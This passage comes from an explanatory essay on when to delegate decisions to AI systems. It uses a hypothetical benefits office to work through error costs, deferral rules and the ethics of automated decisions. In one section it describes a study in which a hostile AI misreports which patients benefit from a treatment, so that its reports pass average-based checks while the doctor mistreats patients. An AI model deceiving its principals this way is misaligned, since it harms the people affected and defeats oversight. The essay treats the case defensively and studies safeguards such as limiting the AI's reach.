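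The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds and experience. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other people with low risk scores.

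An office may not be able to tell which of its reviewers are good enough to be allowed to override the system. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the study's estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges were good. The study also assumes that judges care only about misconduct. That is reasonable for bail in this city, where the law allows them to consider nothing else. In sentencing, though, a judge might override a score because she thinks a crime deserves more punishment, which isn't a mistake in prediction.

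The algorithm here was also a fairly simple points score, so simplicity alone can't explain the disappointing result in Wisconsin. Local fit, strictness and the quality of the judges may matter more.

Judges override risk scores so often that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of general over-reliance. In Virginia, the effect of recommendations on sentences faded over time. But Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who might, for example, expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it.

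### A three-way test for the benefits office

The office should therefore measure the caseworker alone, the agent alone and the pair, and shouldn't assume that adding a reviewer helps. It could send copies of 1,000 new claims down three routes:

1. A caseworker decides the claim without seeing the agent's answer.
2. The agent decides it.
3. A different caseworker sees the agent's decision and can override it.

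Claims should be randomly assigned to caseworkers and routes. Reviewers should have as much time per claim as they would in live use, since a reviewer with an hour to spare may catch mistakes she would miss with a hundred claims waiting. Senior caseworkers then check the decisions without knowing which route each one came from.

Suppose the mistakes come out like this:

| Who decided | Wrong refusals | Wrong payments | Total mistakes |
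|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Agent alone | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Caseworker reviewing the agent | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The agent alone makes the fewest mistakes. But a wrong refusal may leave someone without money for rent, while a wrong payment costs the office money that it can sometimes recover. If the office counts each wrong refusal as three wrong payments, the scores become 180 for the caseworker, 170 for the agent and 140 for the pair. The pair beats the agent whenever a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. The office should choose this weight before it sees the results, so that it can't pick a weight to get the answer it wants.

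## Calculating whether delegation is worth it

After the three-way test, the office has a count of each kind of mistake and a weight for it. Adding the price of running each arrangement gives the expected cost:

expected cost = (wrong refusals × cost of one) + (wrong payments × cost of one) + (claims × running cost per claim)

The office should delegate if this total is lower with the agent than without it. The office's figures in this section are invented and cover a year in which it receives 10,000 claims, 9,000 valid and 1,000 invalid.

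| | Caseworkers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 5%, or 450 | 3%, or 270 |
| Invalid claims paid | 20%, or 200 | 30%, or 300 |
| Total mistakes | 650 | 570 |

The agent makes 80 fewer mistakes. But it refuses 180 fewer valid claims and pays 100 more invalid ones, so the mistakes cost less overall only if:

180 × (cost of a wrong refusal) > 100 × (cost of a wrong payment)

That is, a wrong payment has to be less than 1.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal. So even deciding whether the computer or the person is better at the job takes a value judgement. Comparing total mistakes doesn't avoid that judgement, because it treats both kinds as equally bad.

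The answer also depends on the mix of claims. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were invalid and error rates stayed the same, the agent would refuse 160 fewer valid claims and pay 200 more invalid ones. The limit would then fall from 1.8 to 0.8, and the agent would make more mistakes in total. So the office has to redo the calculation if it starts to attract more invalid claims.

A caseworker's decision costs $30 to make and the agent's costs $2, so the agent saves $280,000 a year in running costs. If a wrong refusal costs $1,000, the agent is worth using as long as a wrong payment costs less than $4,600. Before counting these savings, the limit was $1,800. If a wrong payment costs $2,500, the agent's mistakes cost $70,000 more than the caseworkers' do, which is less than the savings.

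Counting savings is reasonable, since the office can spend the money on other claimants. But the $2 has to include the cost of checking the agent. If senior caseworkers review 5% of its decisions at $60 each, the total is $5 per decision. Most of the cost of a wrong refusal falls on the claimant, so it won't appear in the office's accounts.

Nobody can say exactly how bad a wrong refusal is, but the office only needs to know whether the harm is above or below the limit. Its staff may be unable to agree on a figure and still agree that overpaying someone by a month's supplement is less than 1.8 times as bad as leaving someone without it.

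### Who the mistakes fall on

The total doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose 500 of the valid claims come from people whose employers write payslips by hand, and the agent reads handwriting badly. If 200 of its 270 wrong refusals fall on this group, it refuses 40% of the group's valid claims and only 0.8% of everyone else's. Caseworkers who wrongly refused 5% of valid claims in every group would have turned away 25 of these people.

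The expected cost would be the same if the 270 refusals were spread evenly, so a manager who looked only at the total would approve the agent. Sorting the test results by kind of payslip would quickly reveal the problem. A random sample of 300 valid claims would include about 17 with handwritten payslips, and the agent would refuse about seven of them.

The office could try to improve the agent's reading, or it could leave these claims to caseworkers and the rest to the agent. Splitting the claims this way cuts wrong refusals from 270 to 95, of which the agent makes 70 among the other claimants and the caseworkers make 25 in this group. It costs about $14,000 more in staff time for the valid claims, or $80 for each wrong refusal avoided.

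### Passing on the uncertain cases

Handwritten payslips are easy to set aside because a clerk can see them. An agent can also set claims aside itself, by deciding those it is confident about and passing on the rest. The standard method is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Set the cost of a mistake at 1 and the cost of passing on a case at c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, deciding costs 1 − p on average. So the system should decide only if:

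p > 1 − c

If passing on a case is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the system should decide only when it is more than 80% sure, as in the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). For a yes-or-no question, passing also has to be less than half as bad as a mistake, because otherwise guessing would be at least as good.

The benefits office needs two thresholds, because its two mistakes have different costs. Say that a wrong refusal costs $1,000 and a wrong payment costs $1,500, and that caseworkers make mistakes at their usual rates. If a claim has probability q of being valid, the average cost of each action is:

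- Pay the claim: 1,500 × (1 − q)
- Refuse it: 1,000 × q
- Pass it to a caseworker: 30 + (0.05 × 1,000 × q) + (0.20 × 1,500 × (1 − q))

The agent's $2 cost doesn't affect the choice because it reads every claim anyway. Paying is cheapest when q is above about 94%, and refusing is cheapest when q is below about 26%. Claims in between should go to a caseworker.

Automatically refusing people who have a one in four chance of being entitled to the money seems harsh. If the office thinks so too, it probably believes that a wrong refusal costs more than $1,000. If a wrong refusal costs $3,000, the agent would refuse only when the chance of entitlement is below about 10% and pay when it is above about 87%. Working out the thresholds is therefore a good way to check the prices.

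This method has two problems. Caseworkers probably make more mistakes on the uncertain claims than on the average claim, so passing claims on may help less than calculated. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when a system only estimates them from data, as real systems do. The office can at least check the estimates near its thresholds by collecting the claims that the agent rated about 94% likely to be valid and counting how many were.

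Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for passing a case to a person. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to get that case right, and passes it on if she is more likely to be right than the system. If the agent is 70% sure of a claim and caseworkers get claims like it right 60% of the time, the agent should decide. If the agent is 90% sure and caseworkers get such claims right 97% of the time, it should pass the claim on.

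This requires knowing which cases the person handles better and which the computer does. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the part of the system that routes cases has to be accurate enough to tell them apart, and that this gets harder as the person gets more expert. It becomes impossible when she relies on information that the system can't observe. A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that aren't in his records, so the records can't show when her knowledge will matter.

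Passing on the whole case may also be wasteful. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model sees a patient's vital signs but not the medical history, which an expert could get by talking to the patient. The vital signs narrow the answer to two equally likely possibilities, and the history shows which is right. A model that gets this one fact from the expert is always correct, whereas handing over the case loses what the model worked out from the vital signs. The office's agent may already ask the claimant or caseworker one specific question, and that will often be better than handing over the whole claim.

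### How much splitting the cases helps

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of split on fact-checking. They recruited 1,501 people online, who each judged whether 30 statements were true. The participants could search the web, and they saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to each statement. The researchers used the results to predict how well different arrangements would do:

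| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. People did worse than the AI on those statements even when they could see its answer, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI put it at 50%. But people were right 62% of the time on the statements the AI put at 50%, where it could only guess.

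A second experiment with new participants tested all of these arrangements except the AI alone, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The gain from splitting is small, at 1.8 points over the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they still decided added almost nothing.

The participants were also weak judges. They knew that about 65% of the statements were true, yet they scored only two points higher than someone who answered "true" every time would have. Experienced caseworkers should add more than these participants did, though how much more depends on the claims.

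The benefit of splitting decisions between people and an AI can shrink as the AI improves. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimated that the best split would still send many statements to people but would be only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If they would, an office that splits decisions this way should recalculate the thresholds with each new version, and may find that paying people to take the uncertain cases no longer improves accuracy.

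### Designing the system for the cases it gets

As with the flight-booking agent, the best system to hand cases to may not be the one that is best across all cases. Greenwood and colleagues also show how large the difference can be. In one example there are 16 equally likely situations, each with a correct number to choose. The person sees only the row, and the machine sees only the column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
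|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty for a wrong choice is the square of the distance from the correct number. A machine designed to work alone would choose the average of each column, such as 14 in the first. But the person always knows the answer in row 3, so she never hands that row over. The machine does better if it ignores row 3 and chooses 5.33 in the first column, the average of 8, 0 and 8.

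The pair's average penalty is 54.5 with the machine designed to work alone and 5.33 with the machine designed for the cases it will get. But the second machine has a higher penalty by itself, about 268 against 202, so a buyer who compared the two machines on the full set of cases would pick the wrong one.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find the best design in every setting, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Designers can instead release a machine, see which cases people hand over, redesign it for those and repeat. This process can settle on a poor design, though in simulations the final design was usually nearly as good as the best one. A company that wants people to use its machine for as many cases as possible may get much worse results, because in some settings the machine that people would use most does worse than one that leaves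 more of the work to them.

### Accuracy, values and reach

So far the agent has differed from the caseworkers only in its mistakes. But an agent may also have different goals from the person who delegates to it, or be able to do things that she can't. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

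The standard for a person to hand every possible decision to an agent is extremely high. Even if the agent shares her values, she has to trust its beliefs completely, which means that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that much too. If its values may differ from hers, she must agree with how it ranks the options once she knows what it believes and wants. If she doesn't meet the condition for her case, there is some decision she would be better off making herself.

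Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and her agent will say either 60% or 40%. She believes the agent is too cautious, and is certain that it will rain if the agent says 60% and stay dry if the agent says 40%. She should let the agent decide any bet on rain, although she will sometimes disagree with it. For example, an agent that believes 60% will decline a bet that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. She would accept the bet if she knew the agent's estimate, but without the agent she would have declined it too.

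The main example shows how different values can cancel out the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. The box is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it.

Bob can decide for her. Before he does, he learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shares her values, he opens the box whenever the average of the two remaining values is positive. But his values may be distorted. He may see every payoff as 4 higher than it is to Alice, or as 3 lower. The table shows what Alice gets in each of the six equally likely situations:

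| In the box | Ruled out | Average of the other two | Bob shares her values | Bob adds 4 | Bob subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1.5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

If Bob has the same values as Alice, he gets her 2.33, so she should delegate. If his values are distorted and each distortion is equally likely, he gets her about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

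Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict, but they get Bob's score wrong. Scores are losses minus gains, so lower is better. They give Bob −0.92 and Alice −2.00, but their printed sum for Bob leaves out some of his gains. Their own table of his choices gives −1.83, so Alice is only slightly better off deciding alone.

The table also shows that different values do harm only when they change a choice. If Bob added less than 1 to every payoff, or subtracted less than 1.5, he would make the same choices as an agent with Alice's values. When he adds 4, he always opens the box, as Alice would, so she neither gains from his information nor loses anything. Similarly, an agent that is slightly too generous to claimants will change the result only for close claims.

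Reach can matter more than either of the other two factors. In another of their examples, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, and each gets a random box from those they can reach. Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and leaves the last one closed if she gets it. Bob can reach those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.90, so Bob could be somewhat greedy and still be worth using. But if the extra boxes held large losses and Bob's values were distorted, his extra reach would make things worse. The benefits office's list of forbidden actions limits the agent's reach, since an agent that can't stop existing payments can't wrongly stop one.

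The theory assumes that both sides always choose the option with the highest expected value for them. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, particularly of AI systems. Alice also has to know how likely each distortion is, and an office has no obvious way to estimate that for a language model.

The office may not need to know why the agent makes errors, at least for the claims it has tested. In a shadow trial, paying an invalid claim counts as the same error whether the agent misread a payslip or was too generous, so the error rates already include both problems. The cause matters when the office extends the agent to new kinds of claim. Clearer payslips would fix the misreading but wouldn't make the agent less generous.

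### When the agent's motives are unknown

Long before anyone wanted to delegate to AI systems, economists studied delegation, mostly by a boss to a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority. As *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises it, someone may have the right to decide on paper, but whoever controls the information has real authority. A caseworker who approves the agent's decisions may have only formal authority if the agent chooses which facts she sees. In 2002, Wouter Dessein argued that whether a boss should hand over a decision or keep it and ask for advice depends on how far her interests differ from the subordinate's.

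Herrmann and colleagues build on this work without assuming that the boss knows how the subordinate is biased. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) goes further and considers an AI that may be trying to do harm. In its example, a treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without more information, a doctor should treat nobody and get 0.

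The doctor now gives an AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. If the smaller group contains everyone who benefits and the AI reports this honestly, the doctor gets 0.4. But a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group benefits and two thirds of the larger group do. That also averages to 40% overall, which is consistent with what the doctor knows. She treats the larger group, helps nobody and gets −0.6. So checking that the AI's reports match known averages isn't enough to catch it. Similarly, if 90% of claims are valid, an agent that approves 90% of them could still be approving invalid claims and rejecting valid ones.

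The doctor can instead limit how many patients the AI can affect. If the treatment works for 25% of patients and the AI can only separate out 1% of them, it can't make her mistreat more than that 1%. Whatever it reports about the small group, the known average keeps her estimate of the success rate in the large group close to 25%, so she won't treat those patients. The limit works less well if the treatment helps half of the patients, because a small lie can push her estimate for the large group just above 50%. The limit also reduces the benefit of a good AI, since letting the AI separate out a larger share of patients raises the best possible result as well as lowering the worst.

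Hostility is an extreme assumption for a benefits agent, but the same limit also works against unintended faults, because it doesn't depend on why the agent is wrong.

### Mistakes that are permanent or repeated

The expected-cost rule recommends delegating even if the agent's expected cost is only slightly lower. That is reasonable when the office can correct the agent's mistakes, because it can try the agent, watch the results and stop delegating if they are bad. Herrmann and colleagues point out that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If a wrong refusal leads to an eviction, a later payment won't get the claimant her flat back, so the office should require a clearly lower expected cost before it delegates.

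One way to set the margin is to use the upper end of the confidence interval for the agent's error rate. If the agent wrongly refused 9 of 300 valid claims in the trial, its measured rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. The upper end is above the caseworkers' 5%, so the agent could be worse than they are. If it wrongly refused 30 of 1,000, the interval would run from about 2.0% to 4.3%, and even the upper end would be better than the caseworkers' rate.

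But waiting for more evidence can harm people. Caseworkers make 450 wrong refusals a year, which can also end in eviction. If the agent is as good as it looks, each year of delay means 180 more wrong refusals. A larger trial is therefore better than a longer one, and an office that demands too wide a margin may harm more people than it protects.

Repeated mistakes are a stronger reason for caution, because every copy of the agent has the same faults, while caseworkers make different mistakes. If there were a 1 in 50 chance each year that an update made the agent refuse half of all valid claims before anyone noticed, the expected number of wrong refusals would rise from 270 to about 355. That is fewer than the caseworkers make, so delegation is still worth it under the rule.

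But the rule assumes that each mistake costs the same, however many there are. If the appeals staff can correct 500 wrong refusals a year, they can deal with 270 in about six months. They would need nine years to deal with 4,500, and by then most of those claimants would have lost much more than $1,000 each. On the other hand, one repair to the agent fixes a fault for every later claim, whereas caseworkers have to be retrained one at a time, though this helps only if someone finds the fault early.

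The office could raise the price it puts on a wrong refusal to allow for such years, but it would have to guess how often they happen. Limiting the agent's share of the claims is simpler. If the agent decides only a tenth of them, the same fault would cause 450 wrong refusals, about as many as the caseworkers make in a normal year. But in a good year, the agent would then prevent 18 wrong refusals instead of 180.

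## Reasons of value for and against a computer deciding

Even if the office calculates that using the agent is better, some people will object that a computer should not decide whether someone can pay the rent. Others will say that if the agent wrongly refuses fewer people, the office needs a very good reason not to use it. Moor thought that general attitudes like these couldn't replace examining the particular case, and he argued against three rules that sound sensible.

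### Three rules that Moor rejects

A rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make would protect some choices worth keeping. For example, a computer could competently choose which shoe a woman puts on first in the morning, and letting it do so would make her life worse. But Moor imagines a computer whose diagnoses and suggested treatments save many lives. In that case he sees "a powerful moral argument for letting computers decide," even if people would like to make those medical decisions themselves.

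This example is a stronger argument against doctors' claim to decide than against patients'. A doctor's enjoyment of diagnosis can't justify patients' deaths. A patient who wants to decide about his own body has a better claim, and hospitals generally let competent adults refuse life-saving treatment. Moor's computer only diagnoses and suggests, so the patient can take its advice and still make the decision. Moor can justify handing the decision over only if people do worse when they keep the last word, as they did when they overruled the AI about which hotel reviews were fake.

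Another rule is that computers should never make a decision that people make better. Moor replies that some factory work and long space flights are so boring, slow or dangerous that it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people from them. The benefits office calculation already conflicts with this rule, since at some prices the savings in running costs outweighed the agent's costlier mistakes.

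Whether that is fair depends on who is harmed by the worse decisions. If a factory's machines spoil a few more parts, the owner loses some money, but the workers are safer. If the office gave its dullest claims to a worse agent, the caseworkers would be spared tedious work, but the claimants would suffer from the extra mistakes. Moor's examples refute the rule as he words it, but they don't refute a narrower rule that an office shouldn't make its staff's lives easier in ways that harm other people, unless those people also gain or agree to it.

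The last rule is that computers should never make a decision that people can't override. Moor imagines computers that drive far more safely than people, and passengers who cause accidents whenever they take over. He argues that it would then be better to make overriding impossible, at least in practice.

That shows that a passenger shouldn't be able to grab the wheel, but a regulator could still have the power to ban the cars from the roads. Moor needs somebody to have that power, because the duty to keep asking whether a computer should decide is pointless if nobody can act on the answer. So the rule is sound if "override" means taking back the power to decide. It protects least against decisions that are quick and permanent, since taking the power back doesn't undo them.

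### The decision that Moor keeps for people

Moor's alternative to these rules, his instrumental view, is to decide case by case according to what serves people's goals and values. These values can include more than lives and money. If people value having another person judge them, a computer can't give them that, and the loss counts against the computer along with its mistakes. But no such value automatically outweighs the others.

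His one exception is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which matter more, because we judge every other decision by them. He lists promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding. He wants to rule out, for example, a computer that promotes the welfare of computers at the expense of people, or one that treats inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning. He thought this prohibition would have very little downside, because people rarely change their basic goals.

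### Values inside ordinary decisions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that people can't keep values for themselves in this way, because the decisions that computers make involve values.

To decide whether a dying mother is a "good reason" for applying for benefits five weeks late, the agent has to weigh grief against punctuality without being told how. After a thousand such claims, the agent has set the office's policy on how much grief excuses. Decisions that look purely technical can also involve values. The Oxford Uehiro Centre points out on its blog that many operational decisions, such as the trades that algorithms make on financial markets, have moral consequences and so could count as partly moral.

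Moor can't reply that the values belong to the designers, because he insists that computers do decide. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) discusses a bridge whose racist architect designs it to discriminate against Black people. The values there are the architect's, since the bridge doesn't decide anything.

People also can't write down all their values in advance for a computer to follow, because they rely on values they aren't aware of, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives an example of what happens when they try. Google wanted its Gemini image generator to avoid stereotypes, so it added hidden instructions that favoured diversity. In February 2024, when users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, Gemini produced a racially diverse group. Google's staff had chosen the value but hadn't settled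 where it should give way to historical accuracy, so in practice the software decided. Moor wanted to leave such priorities among values to people.

Johnson's objection therefore defeats the idea that people can settle the values first and leave the computer with only the facts. But people can still find out which priorities a computer is applying and change them. Suppose the agent must either pay or refuse each claim, and refuses when the chance that the claim is valid falls below q. Whoever designed it, it is acting as if one wrong refusal were as bad as w wrong payments, where:

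w = (1 − q) / q

If the agent switches from paying to refusing when the probability that a claim is valid falls below 40%, it treats a wrong refusal as 1.5 times as bad as a wrong payment (w = 1.5). An office that thinks a wrong refusal is three times as bad should want the agent to switch at 25%. By testing where the agent switches, the office can detect a weighting that nobody chose.

The goal of a decision may be easier to make explicit when a computer decides than when people do. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a study by Simone Zhang and Rebecca Johnson of how US housing authorities allocate assistance. The authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic goal. To build a predictive system, they would have had to agree on an explicit target.

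Moor's exception holds up only as a duty to choose the priorities that people can state, look for the remaining priorities in the results, and stay able to change both. An office would breach this duty if it asked a language model how bad a wrong refusal is and copied the answer into its settings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats choosing values or principles as a task that comes before building them in, and finds many reasonable candidates even after setting religious beliefs aside. Formosa and Ryan argue in *Making Moral Machines* that as machines enter more of social life, there are strong reasons to keep developing machines with moral skills. That is a sensible response to Johnson, but people would still need their own values to judge whether a machine's moral skills were good.

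### Weizenbaum's judge

No test result could answer Weizenbaum's objection. In a 1976 book that Moor quotes, he accepts that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these may be "correct." But he thinks people ought not to give computers such work, because computers reach their decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept." In his view, any intelligence a computer has is alien to human concerns, so its grounds for deciding, like those of an outsider to a culture, can't suit the people it decides about.

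Moor replies that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the members of a remote tribe better than any of them could, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also asks whether "bases" refers to the computer's internal workings or to the reasons it gives. Weizenbaum hasn't shown that either must always be unacceptable.

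This is a convincing answer to the claim that computers can't be competent. But the visiting doctor is unfamiliar only with the tribe's customs. She has been ill and afraid, and she knows that she will die. A computer could have any amount of information about fear and still not be in her position. That hardly matters to a patient who just wants the right antibiotic, but it may matter to a man about to be sentenced to life in prison, if part of what he deserves is to be judged by someone who could be in his place.

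The doctor's competence also doesn't entitle her to run the tribe, just as a foreign judge who had mastered its laws would still have no right to try its members. Moor concedes that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions, but he doesn't say what they are. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, think people overlook something like this whenever they defend automation by listing the failings of human deciders, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Several candidates for those considerations come up repeatedly.

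### Dignity and recognition

Susienka argues that people in some positions, such as judges and doctors, have a duty to "bear the moral weight" of their decisions. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves to have a human being who understands what is at stake make the decision and communicate it. Otherwise the person goes without what philosophers call recognition respect, which roughly means that others take seriously that they are dealing with a person. The loss remains even if every expert agrees that the computer was right.

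In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq distrusts arguments from dignity. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices used the word in five senses, and Huq thinks the concept is useful only as part of a fuller moral theory. Susienka lists him among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but he argues that no general right of this kind has a sound justification. His strongest reply to the dignity arguments is that an impersonal machine might respect a claimant's or defendant's dignity more than a human would. A human decision may mean standing in front of a powerful stranger who goes through her flaws, ranks her in a hurry and perhaps dislikes her, while other people watch. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese quotes this passage in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

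Huq and Susienka could both be right, because Huq describes how people are often treated and Susienka describes how they deserve to be treated. But Susienka's argument has little force in an office that won't give its staff time to think. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada's employment agency planned to use AI to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then draft a ruling for a human referee to review and sign. It is hard to see how anyone could bear much moral weight for a ruling in five minutes.

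The argument also applies far more to bad news than to good. Few people would feel degraded if a computer approved their claim and paid them promptly. This gives the benefits office a reason to let the agent approve claims alone, but to have a caseworker consider each refusal with enough time to do it properly.

### Someone to hold responsible

If a man punches you, you can resent him for it, but it makes no sense to resent a cat for biting you. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* uses this contrast to argue that computers are not moral agents either, so nobody would be responsible for a decision that a computer originated, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) also concludes that computers can't be moral agents, because they have no mental states and can't freely intend to act.

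Some writers doubt that handing a decision to a computer leaves a gap in responsibility. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but we hold him responsible because he chose to drink and drive. On this view, whoever chose to install the computer is responsible in the same way. Johnson argued in the American magazine Reason that human responsibility would keep automated tools in check, because lawyers, insurers and the media make the tools' creators fear liability.

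Holding people liable for handing a decision to a computer works well when they chose carelessly, but less well when they took care. If the head of claims tested the agent thoroughly and it still refuses a valid claim, she did nothing wrong, yet the claimant has lost money he should have had. Fear of liability also depends on victims finding out what happened and being able to afford a lawyer.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that a responsibility gap can be partly welcome. In their example, a government must choose whether officials or an AI system will decide who gets financial aid, and both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. Either way, some people don't get aid they should get. But if officials decide, some of them also become responsible for wronging someone, which is a further harm.

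That is obviously bad for the officials, since they may face blame, punishment and guilt. The more disputed claim is that it is bad for them even if nobody ever finds out. The paper supports this claim with an example in which your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, have died in a fight. One attacked the other, who was only defending herself, and only you will ever see the evidence of who the attacker was. You would still hope that it wasn't Anna, so it seems that being responsible for a wrong can make a life worse without any further consequences.

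Automation also takes away the chance to be responsible for doing right. Mainz and colleagues respond to this objection by imagining a recruiter who can either judge two applicants correctly, or judge three correctly and reject a fourth because of the applicant's race. If each right decision added 10 points and each wrong one subtracted 10, both options would score 20, but most people would rather make only the two right decisions. So avoiding wrongs seems to matter more than making additional right decisions.

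The example is less convincing for an ordinary office. Racial prejudice is a serious wrong, but a caseworker who misreads a payslip has mostly made a mistake. The benefit also goes to the caseworkers, while the claimants lose someone to blame, question or expect an apology from. Mainz and colleagues claim only that the gap has some value and that other reasons may outweigh it. They also allow that doctors might object to being replaced for their own good.

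The philosopher Christian List, by contrast, thinks society should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. An office can meet part of that demand by naming a person who is responsible for the agent's decisions, as the head of claims is.

### The chance to object

An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor didn't get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The result was wrong, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

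Taylor's problem is why Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want each person to be able to contest an AI decision, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. An audit may find that a system makes too many mistakes about tenants without finding what it got wrong about a particular tenant.

The best reply is that people need their objections heard, which doesn't require a person to make the original decision. The hearing might not need a person either. Coglianese writes that customers who have had to use eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers are apparently more likely to return than customers who have never had a dispute. Huq argues more generally that if a system is faulty, people should get a better system instead of a less accurate human.

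However, as Huq recognises, people object for different reasons. Some want to correct or add a fact, which a computer can handle if its designers gave it a way to take in new facts. Others accept the facts but want an exception to the rule. A program that only applies the rules can't grant one, so somebody needs the authority to decide that breaking the rule would serve its purpose better.

A human decision maker doesn't guarantee a real hearing. Over about 20 years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud because of flawed software. The people who made those decisions believed the computer. The accused needed someone with the time, access and willingness to question its figures. European law gives people a right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that this right has failed on every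 ground offered for it, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

### The authority to decide

A stranger who knows the tax rules perfectly still has no authority to send you a tax bill. Moor's distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide explains why, and it implies that a competent computer may not be entitled to decide. The fairness textbook's chapter on legitimacy puts this issue before any question about equal treatment. For example, making facial recognition equally accurate for every race doesn't address the objection to its use for oppression.

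But a caseworker has no natural right to decide claims either. Her decisions count because a legislature passed a law and an agency hired her under it. The legislature could give a computer the same power, and voters who disliked this could elect people to take it away.

This reply holds only if the legislature, or someone it has authorised, made that choice. An agency that buys software can change who decides without any vote. If the law tells an official to use her discretion, the agency may be replacing human judgment that the legislature wanted.

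Some legal theorists hold that the law earns a citizen's allegiance partly by letting her take part in decisions about her. Huq doubts that a state has to involve people personally to be legitimate. He notes that even in American criminal trials, most defendants act through a lawyer. He therefore thinks the right to counsel protects their choice of representative, not participation for its own sake.

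### Keeping human judgement in use

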